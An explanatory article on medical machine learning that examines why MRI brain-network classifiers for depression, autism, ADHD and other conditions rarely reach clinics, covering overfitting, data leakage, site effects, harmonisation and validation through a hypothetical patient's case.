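# Why machine-learning diagnosis from MRI brain networks has hardly reached the clinic

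## How a brain scan becomes a diagnostic score

A brain-network classifier is a computer model that takes a map of the connections in one person's brain, measured with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Researchers have built these models for conditions including depression, schizophrenia, autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease. Much of their appeal is in psychiatry, where most disorders have no reliable biological test and doctors still diagnose mainly from interviews, medical history and the criteria in a manual.

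Few of these models have reached patients. In *Advancing brain network models to reconcile functional neuroimaging and clinical research*, Kobeleva, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) found only one established clinical use for functional MRI (fMRI), the type of scan most of the models depend on. Surgeons use it to locate important areas before operating on epilepsy or a tumour. In *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI*, Chan, Girish and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies of one popular model type and described clinical adoption as rare. An exception is a depression marker based on brain networks, which Japan has approved. A common explanation is that the models are opaque, and doctors will not act on a score if they cannot follow how it was produced. To judge that explanation, readers need to know how a model turns a scan into a score.

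Anna, a hypothetical patient, is 42 and has had low mood and poor sleep for two months. Her psychiatrist sends her for a brain scan. The steps below follow a depression classifier from *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes the classifier in unusual detail and reports tests on people from hospitals that had played no part in building it.

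### From the scanner to a table of correlations

Anna lies in the scanner for ten minutes of resting-state fMRI, during which the staff ask her to relax, stay awake, look at a cross and think about nothing in particular. Every two or three seconds, the scanner records an image of her whole brain, made up of small cubes called voxels. The brightness of each voxel depends partly on the oxygen in the blood there. Active neurons change the local oxygen level, so the signal reflects brain activity indirectly. These changes in brightness are only about 1 to 2 percent of the image signal, according to *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (Lane, Tripathy and colleagues, 2025).

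Head movement can easily spoil a signal that small. If Anna nods slightly, tissue moves from one voxel into the next, and many voxels change at once for reasons unrelated to her neurons. Software therefore realigns the images and estimates how far her head moved between consecutive images. Yamashita and colleagues deleted every image that followed a movement of more than 0.5 mm, which removed 6.3 percent of the images in an average scan. They excluded 32 participants who had lost far more than that, so a restless patient may get no score. They also subtracted fluctuations that tracked head position, the average signal of the whole brain, and signals from fluid and white matter. Finally, they kept only slow waves lasting between about 12 and 100 seconds.

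The next step is to divide the brain into regions, using a standard atlas, and average the voxels within each one. Yamashita and colleagues used 379 regions, 360 in the cortex and 19 in deeper structures. Other groups use different atlases. In Chan and colleagues' review, 58 percent of the studies used one drawn from the brain of a single healthy young adult, which is not well suited to research on children with autism or ADHD. The depression classifier's accuracy changed little when its developers tried other atlases.

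Anna's scan is now 379 wavy lines, one per region. For each pair of lines the software calculates a correlation, a number that is 1 when the two signals rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. This correlation is the functional connectivity of the two regions. Each of the 379 regions pairs with 378 others, and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the total is

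379 × 378 / 2 = 71,631 connections.

The full table of connection strengths is Anna's connectome. Before using it, Yamashita and colleagues rescaled the correlations and corrected for differences between scanners.

Functional connectivity measures how closely the activity of two regions is correlated, which doesn't show that they are directly connected, because a third region can drive both. Kobeleva and colleagues add that researchers have checked the link between these correlations and neuronal communication much less thoroughly than the link between the fMRI signal and local activity. Structural connectivity comes from a different scan, diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres to estimate the strength of the white-matter pathways between regions. It yields a table of the same shape, and some models use both tables. Most of the diagnostic literature on brain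 networks, and most of what follows, concerns functional connectivity.

### From the table to a probability

To turn 71,631 numbers into one, a model needs examples of people with both a connectome and a diagnosis that the researchers accept as correct, known as the reference standard. Yamashita and colleagues had a large sample for this field, with 713 people from four Japanese sites, of whom 149 had depression. They put the usual range at 100 to 1,000. In *Feeding the machine*, Cwiek, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 250 studies of resting-state classifiers and found a median training sample of 77.

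These studies measure far more connections than they have participants. The Japanese group had about 100 connections for every participant. A study with 90 regions, the median in the Cwiek review, has 4,005 connections, which is 52 per participant if it has 77 participants. In any small group, some connections will separate the patients from the healthy people by chance. A model that relies on them will appear accurate on that group and fail on the next, an error known as overfitting.

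The Japanese group's defence was a penalised linear model. The model multiplies each connection by a weight and adds up the products to give a sum, *s*. It then converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 1 gives 0.73 and a sum of −1 gives 0.27. Training selects weights that give high probabilities to the patients and low ones to the healthy participants. The penalty, called LASSO, grows in proportion to the total size of the weights, so a connection keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty. The weights of most connections fall to exactly zero.

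The group repeated this fitting 100 times on different subsets, each with about 125 patients and 125 healthy people of similar average age. A new person's score is the average of the 100 probabilities, and anything above 0.5 counts as depression. Across the repetitions, 25 connections turned up more often than expected by chance. The correlation in 19 of them was lower in people with depression. The largest difference was in the connection between the left and right insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain.

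Suppose Anna's score is 0.63. The classifier labels her as depressed.

### Testing the score

The usefulness of that label depends on how often the classifier is right about people whose data were not used to train it. Researchers fit a model on a training set and measure its accuracy on a test set of other people. When data are scarce, they use each participant for both training and testing, but in different rounds. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the participants into ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every group has served as the test set. Yamashita and colleagues ran a second cross-validation within each training set to choose the size of the penalty, so that they did not test the classifier on the same people they had used to choose that setting.

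Cross-validation still tests a model on people from the hospitals and scanners that supplied its training data. External validation is a harder test because it uses people from other hospitals. The Japanese group tested its finished model this way on 521 people from five further sites, one of them outside Japan. Only 44 of the 250 studies in the review by Cwiek and colleagues had set aside any data even for a single final test, and accuracy on such data was on average about 13 percent lower than in cross-validation.

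Studies most often report accuracy, the share of people whom a model labels correctly, but this figure can mislead. In the Japanese training data, 564 of the 713 participants were healthy, so a model that called everybody healthy would have been 79 percent accurate without detecting a single case. The failure would show up in the model's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, which would be zero. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears, would be 100 percent.

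On data from the external sites, the depression classifier reached a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 61 percent. It would therefore miss 28 of every 100 people with depression and wrongly flag 39 of every 100 healthy people. Its overall accuracy was 66 percent, reported in the paper's abstract as approximately 70 percent.

These figures depend on the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would produce fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and Anna, who scored 0.63, would be labelled healthy instead of a patient even though her brain had not changed. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The depression classifier's AUC was 0.74, so the patient had the higher score in about three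 out of four such pairs.

### Other kinds of model, and what each lets a user see

A penalised linear model is among the easiest models to inspect. Anna's psychiatrist could, in principle, read a list of connections and their weights and see which connections raised or lowered her score.

The most common choice in the literature, however, is the support vector machine, which appeared in 68.4 percent of the studies that Cwiek and colleagues reviewed. It treats each connectome as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between patients and healthy people. If the boundary is flat, every connection again has a weight, but typically almost none of the weights is zero, so the list of connections that contribute to the score has thousands of entries, and if the boundary is curved, there is no such list. Yamashita and colleagues tried a support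 vector machine and found it no more accurate than LASSO, which they preferred partly because it made the contribution of each connection easier to see.

Graph neural networks treat the connectome as a network, with regions as nodes and the stronger correlations as links. Each node starts with a set of numbers, usually its own row of the connectome. In each round, the model updates a node by mixing its numbers with those of its neighbours, using weights learned during training. After *k* rounds, a node carries information from regions up to *k* links away (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). The model then combines all the nodes into one score. By then, the numbers for Anna's insula also reflect many other regions, and no weight corresponds to a single connection, so researchers have to apply a separate explanation method after training to find out what influenced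 the score.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, do something similar, but they calculate separately for each person how much weight to give every other region when processing each one. A user can display these weights, called attention scores, as a map of the brain. Chan and colleagues place attention scores in a "grey box" category, between models that a person can read directly and models that need explaining afterwards.

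It is unclear whether graph networks and other complex models make diagnosis more accurate. Chan and colleagues found a mean reported accuracy of 75.7 percent among the larger graph-network studies, and concluded that carefully designed networks improve on basic ones. They also noted that many studies neither reported nor controlled the size of their models, which makes it hard to tell what caused the gains. In *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, Han, Su and colleagues (2025) tuned simple and complex models on the same four datasets. Logistic regression and other simple methods matched the best graph networks and transformers and beat most of the other complex models.

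Han and colleagues then varied the number of links in the graph. With no links, the networks don't mix one region's numbers with another's. As the researchers added links, most of the graph networks got worse, probably because a row of the connectome already describes a region's relation to every other region, so mixing rows mostly makes the regions look alike. Only one of the four datasets involved a diagnosis, autism, and graphs built in other ways might behave differently. Even so, a direct comparison like this deserves more weight than accuracy figures from separate papers, which use different data and different standards for a fair baseline.

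The newest methods are meant to work around the shortage of diagnosed patients. Developers first train a large model on scans without diagnoses, for example by hiding most of a recording and making the model fill in the gaps. They then use a small set of diagnosed patients to adapt it to a disease. The scan collections are now very large, with 349,898 sessions from 24 datasets used in *Brain-DiT* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2026). *Large Connectome Model* (2025) reports promising results for autism, Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, and "great potential" for routine clinical use.

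Independent comparisons have found weaker results. Lane and colleagues tested several pretrained models, including their own, on the diagnosis of autism, ADHD, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease. None reliably beat logistic regression on the plain connectome, which scored only 57 to 60 percent on a measure where guessing would score 50. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pretrained models and found accuracies of 56 to 76 percent for Alzheimer's disease and 52 to 60 percent for ADHD. The model that did best on Alzheimer's disease did worst on ADHD. Both groups left the pretrained part unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, so adapting the whole model might work better. The Alzheimer's comparison also included only 230 people, with about 46 in each test set.

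These models are the hardest for Anna's psychiatrist to interpret. The final classifier may be linear, but its inputs are the internal values of a large neural network, and none of them corresponds to a brain region or connection.

### Three meanings of "black box"

People who call such models black boxes may have any of three complaints in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

One complaint is that the models are too complex to understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) applies the term "black box" to a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend", with deep neural networks as the standard case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) gives a useful test, which is whether a person can inspect the whole model at once and work out its output for a given input. Anna's psychiatrist could do this with a calculator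 for a model that uses 25 connections, but not for a graph neural network. The remedy is a simpler model or, failing that, an explanation method.

Another complaint is about secrecy. The same 2018 paper also counts a proprietary function as a black box, however simple it is, so a company could create one by selling a 25-connection formula and refusing to publish the weights. Publishing the weights would remove this opacity immediately, but only for readers who can interpret them. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, treats technical illiteracy as a separate form of opacity. A table of regression weights that is clear to a statistician may mean nothing to a psychiatrist.

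The remaining complaint is that the inputs are hard to interpret. Even with the full formula, a psychiatrist who can see that a low correlation between the left and right insula raised Anna's score would still not know what that correlation means for her. A radiologist who sees a shrunken hippocampus, a structure needed for memory, knows what a normal one looks like and what its loss tends to do, but doctors have no such shared knowledge about the correlation between two regions. Lane and colleagues point out that a radiologist cannot make sense of a raw fMRI recording by looking at it, and the connectome is several processing steps further from anything a doctor has seen.

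Even a linear model can be opaque. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) requires every input to an understandable model to be readily interpretable itself. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), linear models lose their transparency when their inputs are very numerous or heavily engineered. Here the inputs are both, because they are 71,631 correlations that have been filtered, rescaled and corrected for the scanner. Sparsity helps by reducing the number of inputs. According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a linear model with few inputs is easy to grasp, while one with very many is no more interpretable than a compact neural network. But even if only 25 connections are kept, their clinical meaning is still uncertain.

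No change to the software can supply that meaning. Kobeleva and colleagues distinguish two meanings of interpretability: identifying the features that a classifier used and uncovering the biological mechanism behind them. An explanation method can at best identify the features, while uncovering the mechanism takes years of research on what a weak connection does to a person. Anyone who says that opacity keeps these models out of hospitals therefore needs to specify whether the formula is unpublished, too complicated or biologically unexplained, because each problem requires very different work.

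### What has to be in place before a doctor can use the score

Anna's score of 0.63 can help her psychiatrist make a decision only if the classifier works on people like Anna, scanned on this hospital's machine, and not only on the volunteers whose data trained it. The score must also help answer a question the psychiatrist has. Kobeleva and colleagues suggest asking how outcomes in a given group of patients compare between the new diagnostic procedure and the standard one. The depression classifier separates depressed people from healthy ones, which Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge an experienced clinician can already do fairly easily. Telling depression from bipolar disorder is harder and matters more for treatment.

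Even if a score answers the right question, it must be informative enough to change what the psychiatrist believes about the patient and then what they do. Any explanation that comes with the score must accurately reflect how the model produced it. The psychiatrist also has to know when to trust the score and when to overrule it, which depends partly on training and partly on how the software presents the result. Before a company can market the test, a regulator will usually want evidence supporting a stated intended use, which specifies what the test is for, which patients it is meant for and who will use it.

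A failure at any of these points is enough to keep Anna's doctors from using the score, and several are unrelated to whether anyone can understand the model's reasoning. The hospital needs an available scanner, staff who can run the right protocol, software that delivers the result before Anna's next appointment, and someone to pay for a second scan if she moves too much during the first.

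## Why reported accuracy falls on new patients and new scanners

Brain-network classifiers tend to do worse the more strictly researchers test them. In the 250 resting-state studies that Cwiek and colleagues reviewed, median accuracy was 97.1 percent in the few with no separate test, 86.8 percent in those that used cross-validation, and 73.9 percent in those that held back data for a single final test. Even the 73.9 percent may be too high, because when a paper gave several results at its strictest level of testing, the reviewers recorded the best one.

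A hospital needs to know how accurate a model is for its own patients on its own scanner. A published figure can be higher than this accuracy because the researchers got lucky with a small test set or let test data into training. The model may also have learned to recognise something other than the disease, such as the patients' age or the scanner.

### Small test sets

Psychiatrists can mistake bipolar disorder for depression in teenagers, because it often begins with depressive episodes. This is dangerous because antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct patterns of default mode network functional connectivity*, tried to tell the two conditions apart with resting-state fMRI. They scanned 43 adolescents with bipolar disorder and 39 with depression at one Chinese hospital and measured 990 connections in each. They trained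 a support vector machine on 58 of the patients and tested it on the other 24. It labelled 18 correctly, an accuracy of 75 percent.

Another 24 patients would probably have given a different figure. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, which depends on the accuracy *p* and the number of people tested *n*:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 24) = 0.088

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is 17 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. This formula is only approximate with 24 patients, and the exact method that Wang and colleagues used gave 53 to 90 percent. Thirteen of the patients had bipolar disorder, so a model that gave everyone that diagnosis would have been correct for 54 percent of them, which is within the exact interval.

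The researchers then ran a nested tenfold cross-validation on all 82 patients. The AUC fell from 0.734 on the original 24 patients to 0.609, with an interval of 0.482 to 0.725 that includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy was 60 percent, compared with 52 percent for calling every patient bipolar. Leakage is unlikely to explain the drop, because in the original test, as in the new one, the team chose connections using only the training patients. The original 24 patients were probably easier than average for this model to classify. Wang and colleagues describe the performance as "modest and unstable" and say that the classifier is not ready for diagnosis.

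Halving the sampling error in a test takes four times as many people. Measuring an accuracy of 75 percent to within 5 points takes about 288 people. The median test set in the review by Cwiek and colleagues had 39, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Selective reporting

Chance lowers results as often as it raises them, but high results are more likely to be published. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60 percent, tested on 24 patients, will get 18 or more right, or at least 75 percent, about one time in ten. If ten teams each test such a classifier on 24 different patients, the chance that at least one team measures 75 percent or more is about 64 percent. If only that team publishes, then even if nobody made a mistake, the published accuracy will be at least 15 points too high.

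A single laboratory can get the same effect by trying many methods. In *Comprehensive evaluation of pipelines for classification of psychiatric disorders* (2025), Takahara, Kashiwagi and colleagues built 360 depression classifiers from one dataset by combining six ways of dividing the brain into regions, four measures of connectivity, three ways of handling site differences and five learning methods. A researcher could defend any of these choices. Takahara and colleagues set out to compare them and reported how each option performed. When a paper describes only one combination, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose it in advance or after seeing which performed best.

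Papers often describe their methods too incompletely for readers to tell whether a model was overfitted. Cwiek and colleagues planned to look for signs of overfitting in the studies they reviewed, but gave up because so few papers described every step of training. Itani and Rossignol (2020), in *At the Crossroads Between Psychiatry and Machine Learning*, cite a finding that half of studies shared no software and 36 percent gave no access to their data.

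The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), the public collection behind much of the research on autism, has no standard test set, so each team divides the data in its own way. According to *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, published accuracies for autism run from 60 to 90 percent, depending partly on sample size and how researchers validate the model. In *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, Traut, Heuer and colleagues question a 2018 report of more than 95 percent accuracy, which would match the agreement between expert clinicians, because the team had built and tested its model on just 50 autistic people and 42 others. How far to trust a figure that high depends on how many people were in the test set, whether they came from hospitals absent from the training data, and whether their data influenced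 any step before testing.

### Data leakage

The last of those checks is for data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training. It often happens when researchers choose which connections to use. Suppose a team has 80 participants, half of them patients, and 4,005 connections, none of which has anything to do with the disease. By chance alone, about 5 percent of the connections, or 200, will have a correlation with the diagnosis stronger than 0.22, positive or negative. The team keeps those 200 and runs cross-validation. Each test group contains people whose data helped select the connections, so the chance pattern holds for them too, and the model's accuracy will be better than chance even though the connections are pure noise. To prevent this, the team has to select the connections separately within each training set.

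In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such mistakes by making them on purpose. They used four datasets, the largest with almost 8,000 participants, to predict age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values. The table gives their results for one dataset of up to 605 young people. The top row contains the correlations from a correct analysis, and the other rows show how much each mistake changed them.

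| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Choosing connections using all participants | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Duplicating 20 percent of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Putting relatives in both training and test sets | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Removing the effects of traits such as age using all participants | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

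Choosing connections on the full dataset made a model that could not predict attention problems appear to predict them with a correlation of 0.48, which many researchers would consider worth publishing. It also changed which connections the model relied on. It barely improved predictions of age, which the connectome already predicts well, and it affected results least in the largest dataset. This kind of leakage therefore does the most harm when the real signal is weak and the sample is small, as is common in research on psychiatric diagnosis. Rosenblatt and colleagues predicted traits rather than diagnoses, so their exact figures may not apply to diagnosis, but the mechanism is the same.

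In a review of 57 brain-imaging prediction studies, ten may have leaked information by compressing the whole dataset before splitting it. A more recent example may be *A comparative machine learning study of schizophrenia biomarkers derived from functional connectivity* (Shevchenko, Benn and colleagues, 2025). The team compressed data from all 936 people, 248 of them with schizophrenia, before setting aside a quarter of the participants. It ranked the features by how much scrambling each one reduced accuracy on that quarter, then trained classifiers on the top-ranked features and tested them, apparently on the same quarter.

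Accuracy reached 80 percent or more, compared with 73.7 percent for calling everybody healthy. Some classifiers did better on the held-out people than in cross-validation, which Shevchenko and colleagues found reassuring because overfitting doesn't typically produce that pattern. But using the test set to help choose the features could also produce it.

Duplicates can get past even careful researchers. Traut and colleagues ran a competition with hidden test data. They discovered only after it closed that 56 people from a Paris hospital were also in ABIDE, the source of the training data. They removed the duplicates before their main analysis, and the ranking of the ten best entries stayed fairly stable.

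### Age, sex, medication and head movement

A model can pass a fair test and still have learned little about the disease. An early warning came from the ADHD-200 competition of 2011, in which teams tried to diagnose ADHD from brain scans. Eight institutions supplied data on almost 1,000 people aged 7 to 26, according to *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects*. Entrants had to classify each person as healthy or as having one of two types of ADHD. *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis*, by the team that came fifth, says the organisers awarded points for both the basic diagnosis and the type.

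*ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) reported that a classifier using personal characteristics could outperform one using resting-state fMRI. The personal data released with the scans included age, sex, handedness and IQ. If such data predict the diagnosis better than a scan, a hospital has little reason to pay for the scan.

A model can use age even when age isn't one of its inputs. Rosenblatt and colleagues predicted age from the connectome with a correlation of 0.80, so whenever the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, a classifier can score well by picking out older brains. In the schizophrenia data that Shevchenko and colleagues used, the patients were on average four years older than the comparison group, and more than 14 years older at one hospital, Showa University in Japan. The patients also included a higher share of men.

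Head movement raises the same difficulty. It alters the correlations between regions, and people who are unwell may find it harder to lie still. In the schizophrenia study, patients moved an average of 0.19 mm between images, compared with 0.15 mm for the healthy group, even after the researchers had excluded the 60 people who moved most. Wang and colleagues also excluded eight of their 90 patients for excessive movement but none of their 40 healthy volunteers, so their accuracy applies only to patients who can keep still.

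Medication is harder to deal with, since patients often take it and healthy volunteers don't. Nine of Wang and colleagues' participants with bipolar disorder were taking lithium, and nobody else in the study was on any psychiatric drug. When the researchers left those nine out, the differences in connectivity between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Lithium may have caused part of the original differences, or the remaining group may have been too small to show them. Shevchenko and colleagues couldn't examine medication effects because records were missing for many of their patients.

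Researchers can reduce these problems by matching the groups or by subtracting the estimated effect of age, sex and movement from each connection. In the experiments by Rosenblatt and colleagues, skipping the subtraction raised the correlations by about 0.05. Shevchenko and colleagues instead added age, sex, movement and site to their models as covariates. That works in an ordinary statistical comparison, which estimates the effect of disease with the other variables held constant. In a classifier, however, a covariate is another input that the model can use to predict the diagnosis.

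### Site effects

Scanners differ in their hardware and settings, and hospitals give people different instructions during the scan. The resulting differences in the connectome are called site effects. They do little harm if every hospital contributes the same mix of patients and healthy people, but that is rare.

The autism data that Takahara and colleagues used are an extreme case. Of the 125 autistic participants, 115 came from Showa University, as did 101 of the 564 people in the comparison group. A model that learned only to recognise Showa's scanner, and labelled everyone scanned there autistic and everyone else not, would be right about 115 autistic people and 463 others, which is 578 out of 689, or 84 percent.

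The classifiers in the study may not have used this shortcut, because the hospitals followed a common scanning protocol, which should have made their data more alike. But the researchers tested the autism classifiers only by cross-validation within the same hospitals, where the shortcut would work as well in testing as in training. A model that relies on it would fail at a new hospital, which is why external validation is important.

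### Harmonisation

Harmonisation is the statistical removal of site effects. The most common method, ComBat, treats the strength of a connection in one person, *y*, as a sum of parts:

*y* = *a* + *b* + *g* + *d* × *e*

Here *a* is the average strength across all sites, *b* is the amount expected from the person's age, sex and other recorded traits, *g* is the site's shift up or down, *d* is the site's scale, meaning how widely it spreads the values, and *e* is whatever remains, including any effect of disease. Once ComBat has estimated these quantities, it removes the shift and the scale:

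corrected *y* = (*y* − *a* − *b* − *g*) / *d* + *a* + *b*

Suppose a connection has an average strength of 0.30 across all sites. At Anna's hospital, the scanner adds 0.10 and doubles the spread. Anna's measured value is 0.60, and her age and sex make no difference, so *b* is zero. Her corrected value is (0.60 − 0.30 − 0.10) / 2 + 0.30 = 0.40.

ComBat estimates each site's shift from the people scanned there, who may differ from people elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the scanner. A more direct method is to scan the same volunteers at every site. The project that supplied most of Takahara and colleagues' data did this with nine people at four sites. Since the brains are the same everywhere, consistent differences between sites must come from the scanning, and researchers can estimate and subtract them. This method is expensive, however, because volunteers have to visit every new hospital.

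Removing site effects doesn't always improve diagnosis. Takahara and colleagues trained depression classifiers on 713 people and tested them on 449 from four other sites. Correction based on the travelling volunteers did no better than no correction. ComBat significantly lowered performance in the training data, possibly because the proportion of patients differed so much between hospitals. When the researchers swapped the training and test datasets, ComBat made no difference. They suggest that the effects of disease may be distinct enough from those of scanners for the learning method to separate them without correction.

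For autism, two of the ten pipelines the team had selected used ComBat, and both performed poorly. Takahara and colleagues believe that ComBat removed the signal of autism along with the site effect, because nearly all the autistic participants came from one hospital. In support, they found that performance improved when they limited the data to the two hospitals with autistic participants. ComBat may instead have removed scanner differences that the other classifiers were still using as a shortcut. Because 92 percent of the patients were at one site, the data cannot fully separate the two explanations. Shevchenko and colleagues said they did not harmonise their data because doing so could remove real signal.

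Including the diagnosis in *b*, along with age and sex, would keep ComBat from removing the disease's effect. But the corrected scan of each test participant would then depend on that person's diagnosis, which the model is supposed to predict, so Takahara and colleagues left the diagnosis out. Even without the diagnosis, a milder form of leakage occurs when researchers estimate the site effects from training and test participants together. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that this changed the correlations by at most 0.01.

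In a hospital, the larger problem is that ComBat has no estimate of the scanner's effect at a new site. If Anna is the first person scanned there for this test, nobody can tell whether her value of 0.60 reflects her brain or the scanner. The hospital would first have to scan a reference group that includes healthy volunteers as well as patients. If it scanned only its own patients with depression, ComBat would treat the average effect of depression as an effect of the scanner and subtract it from everyone. The hospital might also need to repeat the work after changing the scanner or its settings.

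Some studies avoid leakage by correcting only what they can estimate from the training hospitals. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, fitted ComBat to data from China and applied the fitted correction to data from Japan, without using any information about the Japanese scans. This made the test fair, but the shifts specific to the Japanese scanners must have stayed in the data, because ComBat estimates a separate shift for each site.

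### What the larger tests found

The competition that Traut and colleagues ran in 2018 dealt with several of these problems at once. The organisers gathered scans from 2,117 people, 947 of them autistic. They released 1,150 and kept the other 967 hidden. Entrants submitted code, which the organisers trained on the public data and scored on the hidden data, so no team could tune its model on the hidden data or choose which result to report. The competition drew 589 submissions from 61 teams, and the ten best won cash prizes.

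Combining the ten best entries gave an AUC of 0.80. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 72 percent, well below the 95 percent reported for the study of 92 people. The organisers also calculated that a cut-off that caught almost 89 percent of autistic people wrongly flagged half of the others. A stricter cut-off that flagged only 3 percent of the others found a quarter of the autistic people.

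The organisers saw overfitting even in a contest that rewarded models for working on unseen data. Teams could see their cross-validation scores on the public data during the contest, and some models that scored well on that data did worse on the hidden data.

The models did not always do worse at new hospitals. They did slightly better on the hidden data from the Paris hospital than on the rest, even though its scanner had half the magnetic field strength of all the others. But when the organisers later tried the combined model on scans from EU-AIMS, a European autism project, the AUC fell to 0.72. They suspect it fell because the participants' IQs differed from those in the competition data, in which case harmonising the scanners would not have helped.

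Traut and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising as they added training data, but slowly. They estimated that 10,000 participants would bring the AUC to about 0.83.

For depression, Takahara and colleagues' ten best pipelines averaged 68 percent accuracy both in cross-validation and at the other hospitals, where the AUC was 0.74. The match suggests that large samples and careful methods can keep accuracy from falling sharply at new sites. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used results from both datasets to choose the ten. The drug company Shionogi and the neurotechnology company XNef, which employ several of the researchers, backed the work. Testing hundreds of pipelines brought no clear improvement on the accuracy of approximately 70 percent at external sites that Yamashita and colleagues reported in 2020, using largely the same scans.

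Zheng and colleagues used a graph neural network and more data, from 1,604 people at 17 sites in China. Its accuracy was 74 percent in ordinary cross-validation. They then tested it on each site in turn, after training it on the other 16. Average accuracy fell only to 73 percent, but accuracy at individual sites ranged from 63 to 88 percent. Some of that spread is probably sampling error at the smaller sites, but a hospital adopting the model still could not count on getting the average accuracy.

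When the team tested the model at four Japanese sites, accuracy was between 66 and 74 percent. The abstract also reports a sensitivity of 78 percent in Japan, but this figure appears to be the specificity. At the Hiroshima Rehabilitation Center, Takahara and colleagues list 49 healthy people and 16 with depression. Zheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 74 percent there, a sensitivity of 86 percent and an AUC of 0.62. For a model that gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If the model correctly identified 86 percent of the patients, or 14 of the 16, it would also have to identify 34 of the 49 healthy people to reach 74 percent accuracy, and the AUC would be 0.78. If it instead correctly identified 86 percent of the healthy people, or 42 of the 49, it identified only 6 of the 16 patients, and the AUC is 0.62, as reported.

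The same reading fits the figures for the other three sites. If it is correct, the model found about 56 percent of the people with depression across all four sites. A hospital that relied on the abstract would expect the model to miss about one patient in five, but it probably missed closer to two in five.

Pretrained brain models have not yet solved the problem. The eight that Ye and colleagues compared in 2026 still did poorly on ADHD, fifteen years after the competition in which personal details could predict the diagnosis better than the scans did.

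### Patients hidden by the average

A single accuracy figure can also hide a group of patients for whom the model doesn't work. Suppose 80 percent of the people in a test are male. A classifier that is right about 80 percent of the males and 55 percent of the females will be 75 percent accurate overall, although it is little better than a coin toss for the females.

Autism research runs this risk because 80 percent of the people in the competition data were male and half were under 14. In ABIDE, 97 percent had an IQ above 80, so people with both autism and an intellectual disability were almost absent. A model's good result on such data is weak evidence that it would work for an autistic woman of 40 or a child who doesn't speak.

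Few studies make it possible to check whether accuracy differs between groups of patients. Only 5.6 percent of those in the review by Cwiek and colleagues reported the participants' race, and about a quarter reported how long ago the patients had been diagnosed. Most test sets are also too small to divide into such groups. The median test set in that review had 39 people. If 20 percent of them were women and girls, that would be eight people, and an accuracy of 75 percent for that group would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

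Severity of illness can also affect accuracy. The depressed participants in Takahara and colleagues' two datasets had average scores of 25 and 30 on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire on which 20 to 28 usually means moderate depression and anything higher means severe. If Anna's symptoms are mild, the method may be less accurate for her than the 68 percent reported in those patients.

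## What a score can tell a doctor about one patient

Even if a classifier remains accurate at Anna's hospital, her psychiatrist still has to work out what a score of 0.63 means for her. Accuracy measures how often the model matched an existing diagnosis, usually when distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers with one scan per person. Those diagnoses may be wrong, the people a psychiatrist sees are not healthy volunteers, and a second scan might give a different score.

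### How often two clinicians agree

The reference standard for most psychiatric diagnoses is a clinician's judgement. Researchers check how repeatable it is by having two people assess the same patient separately. They then calculate kappa, which corrects the agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers asked 60 people the same standardised questions twice, about nine days apart. Both interviews found a history of depression in 17 people and none in 37, so they agreed on 54 of the 60, or 90 percent. Each round found depression in a third of the people, and two interviewers who each gave that diagnosis to a random third would agree 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3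 × 2/3 = 55.6 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.775.

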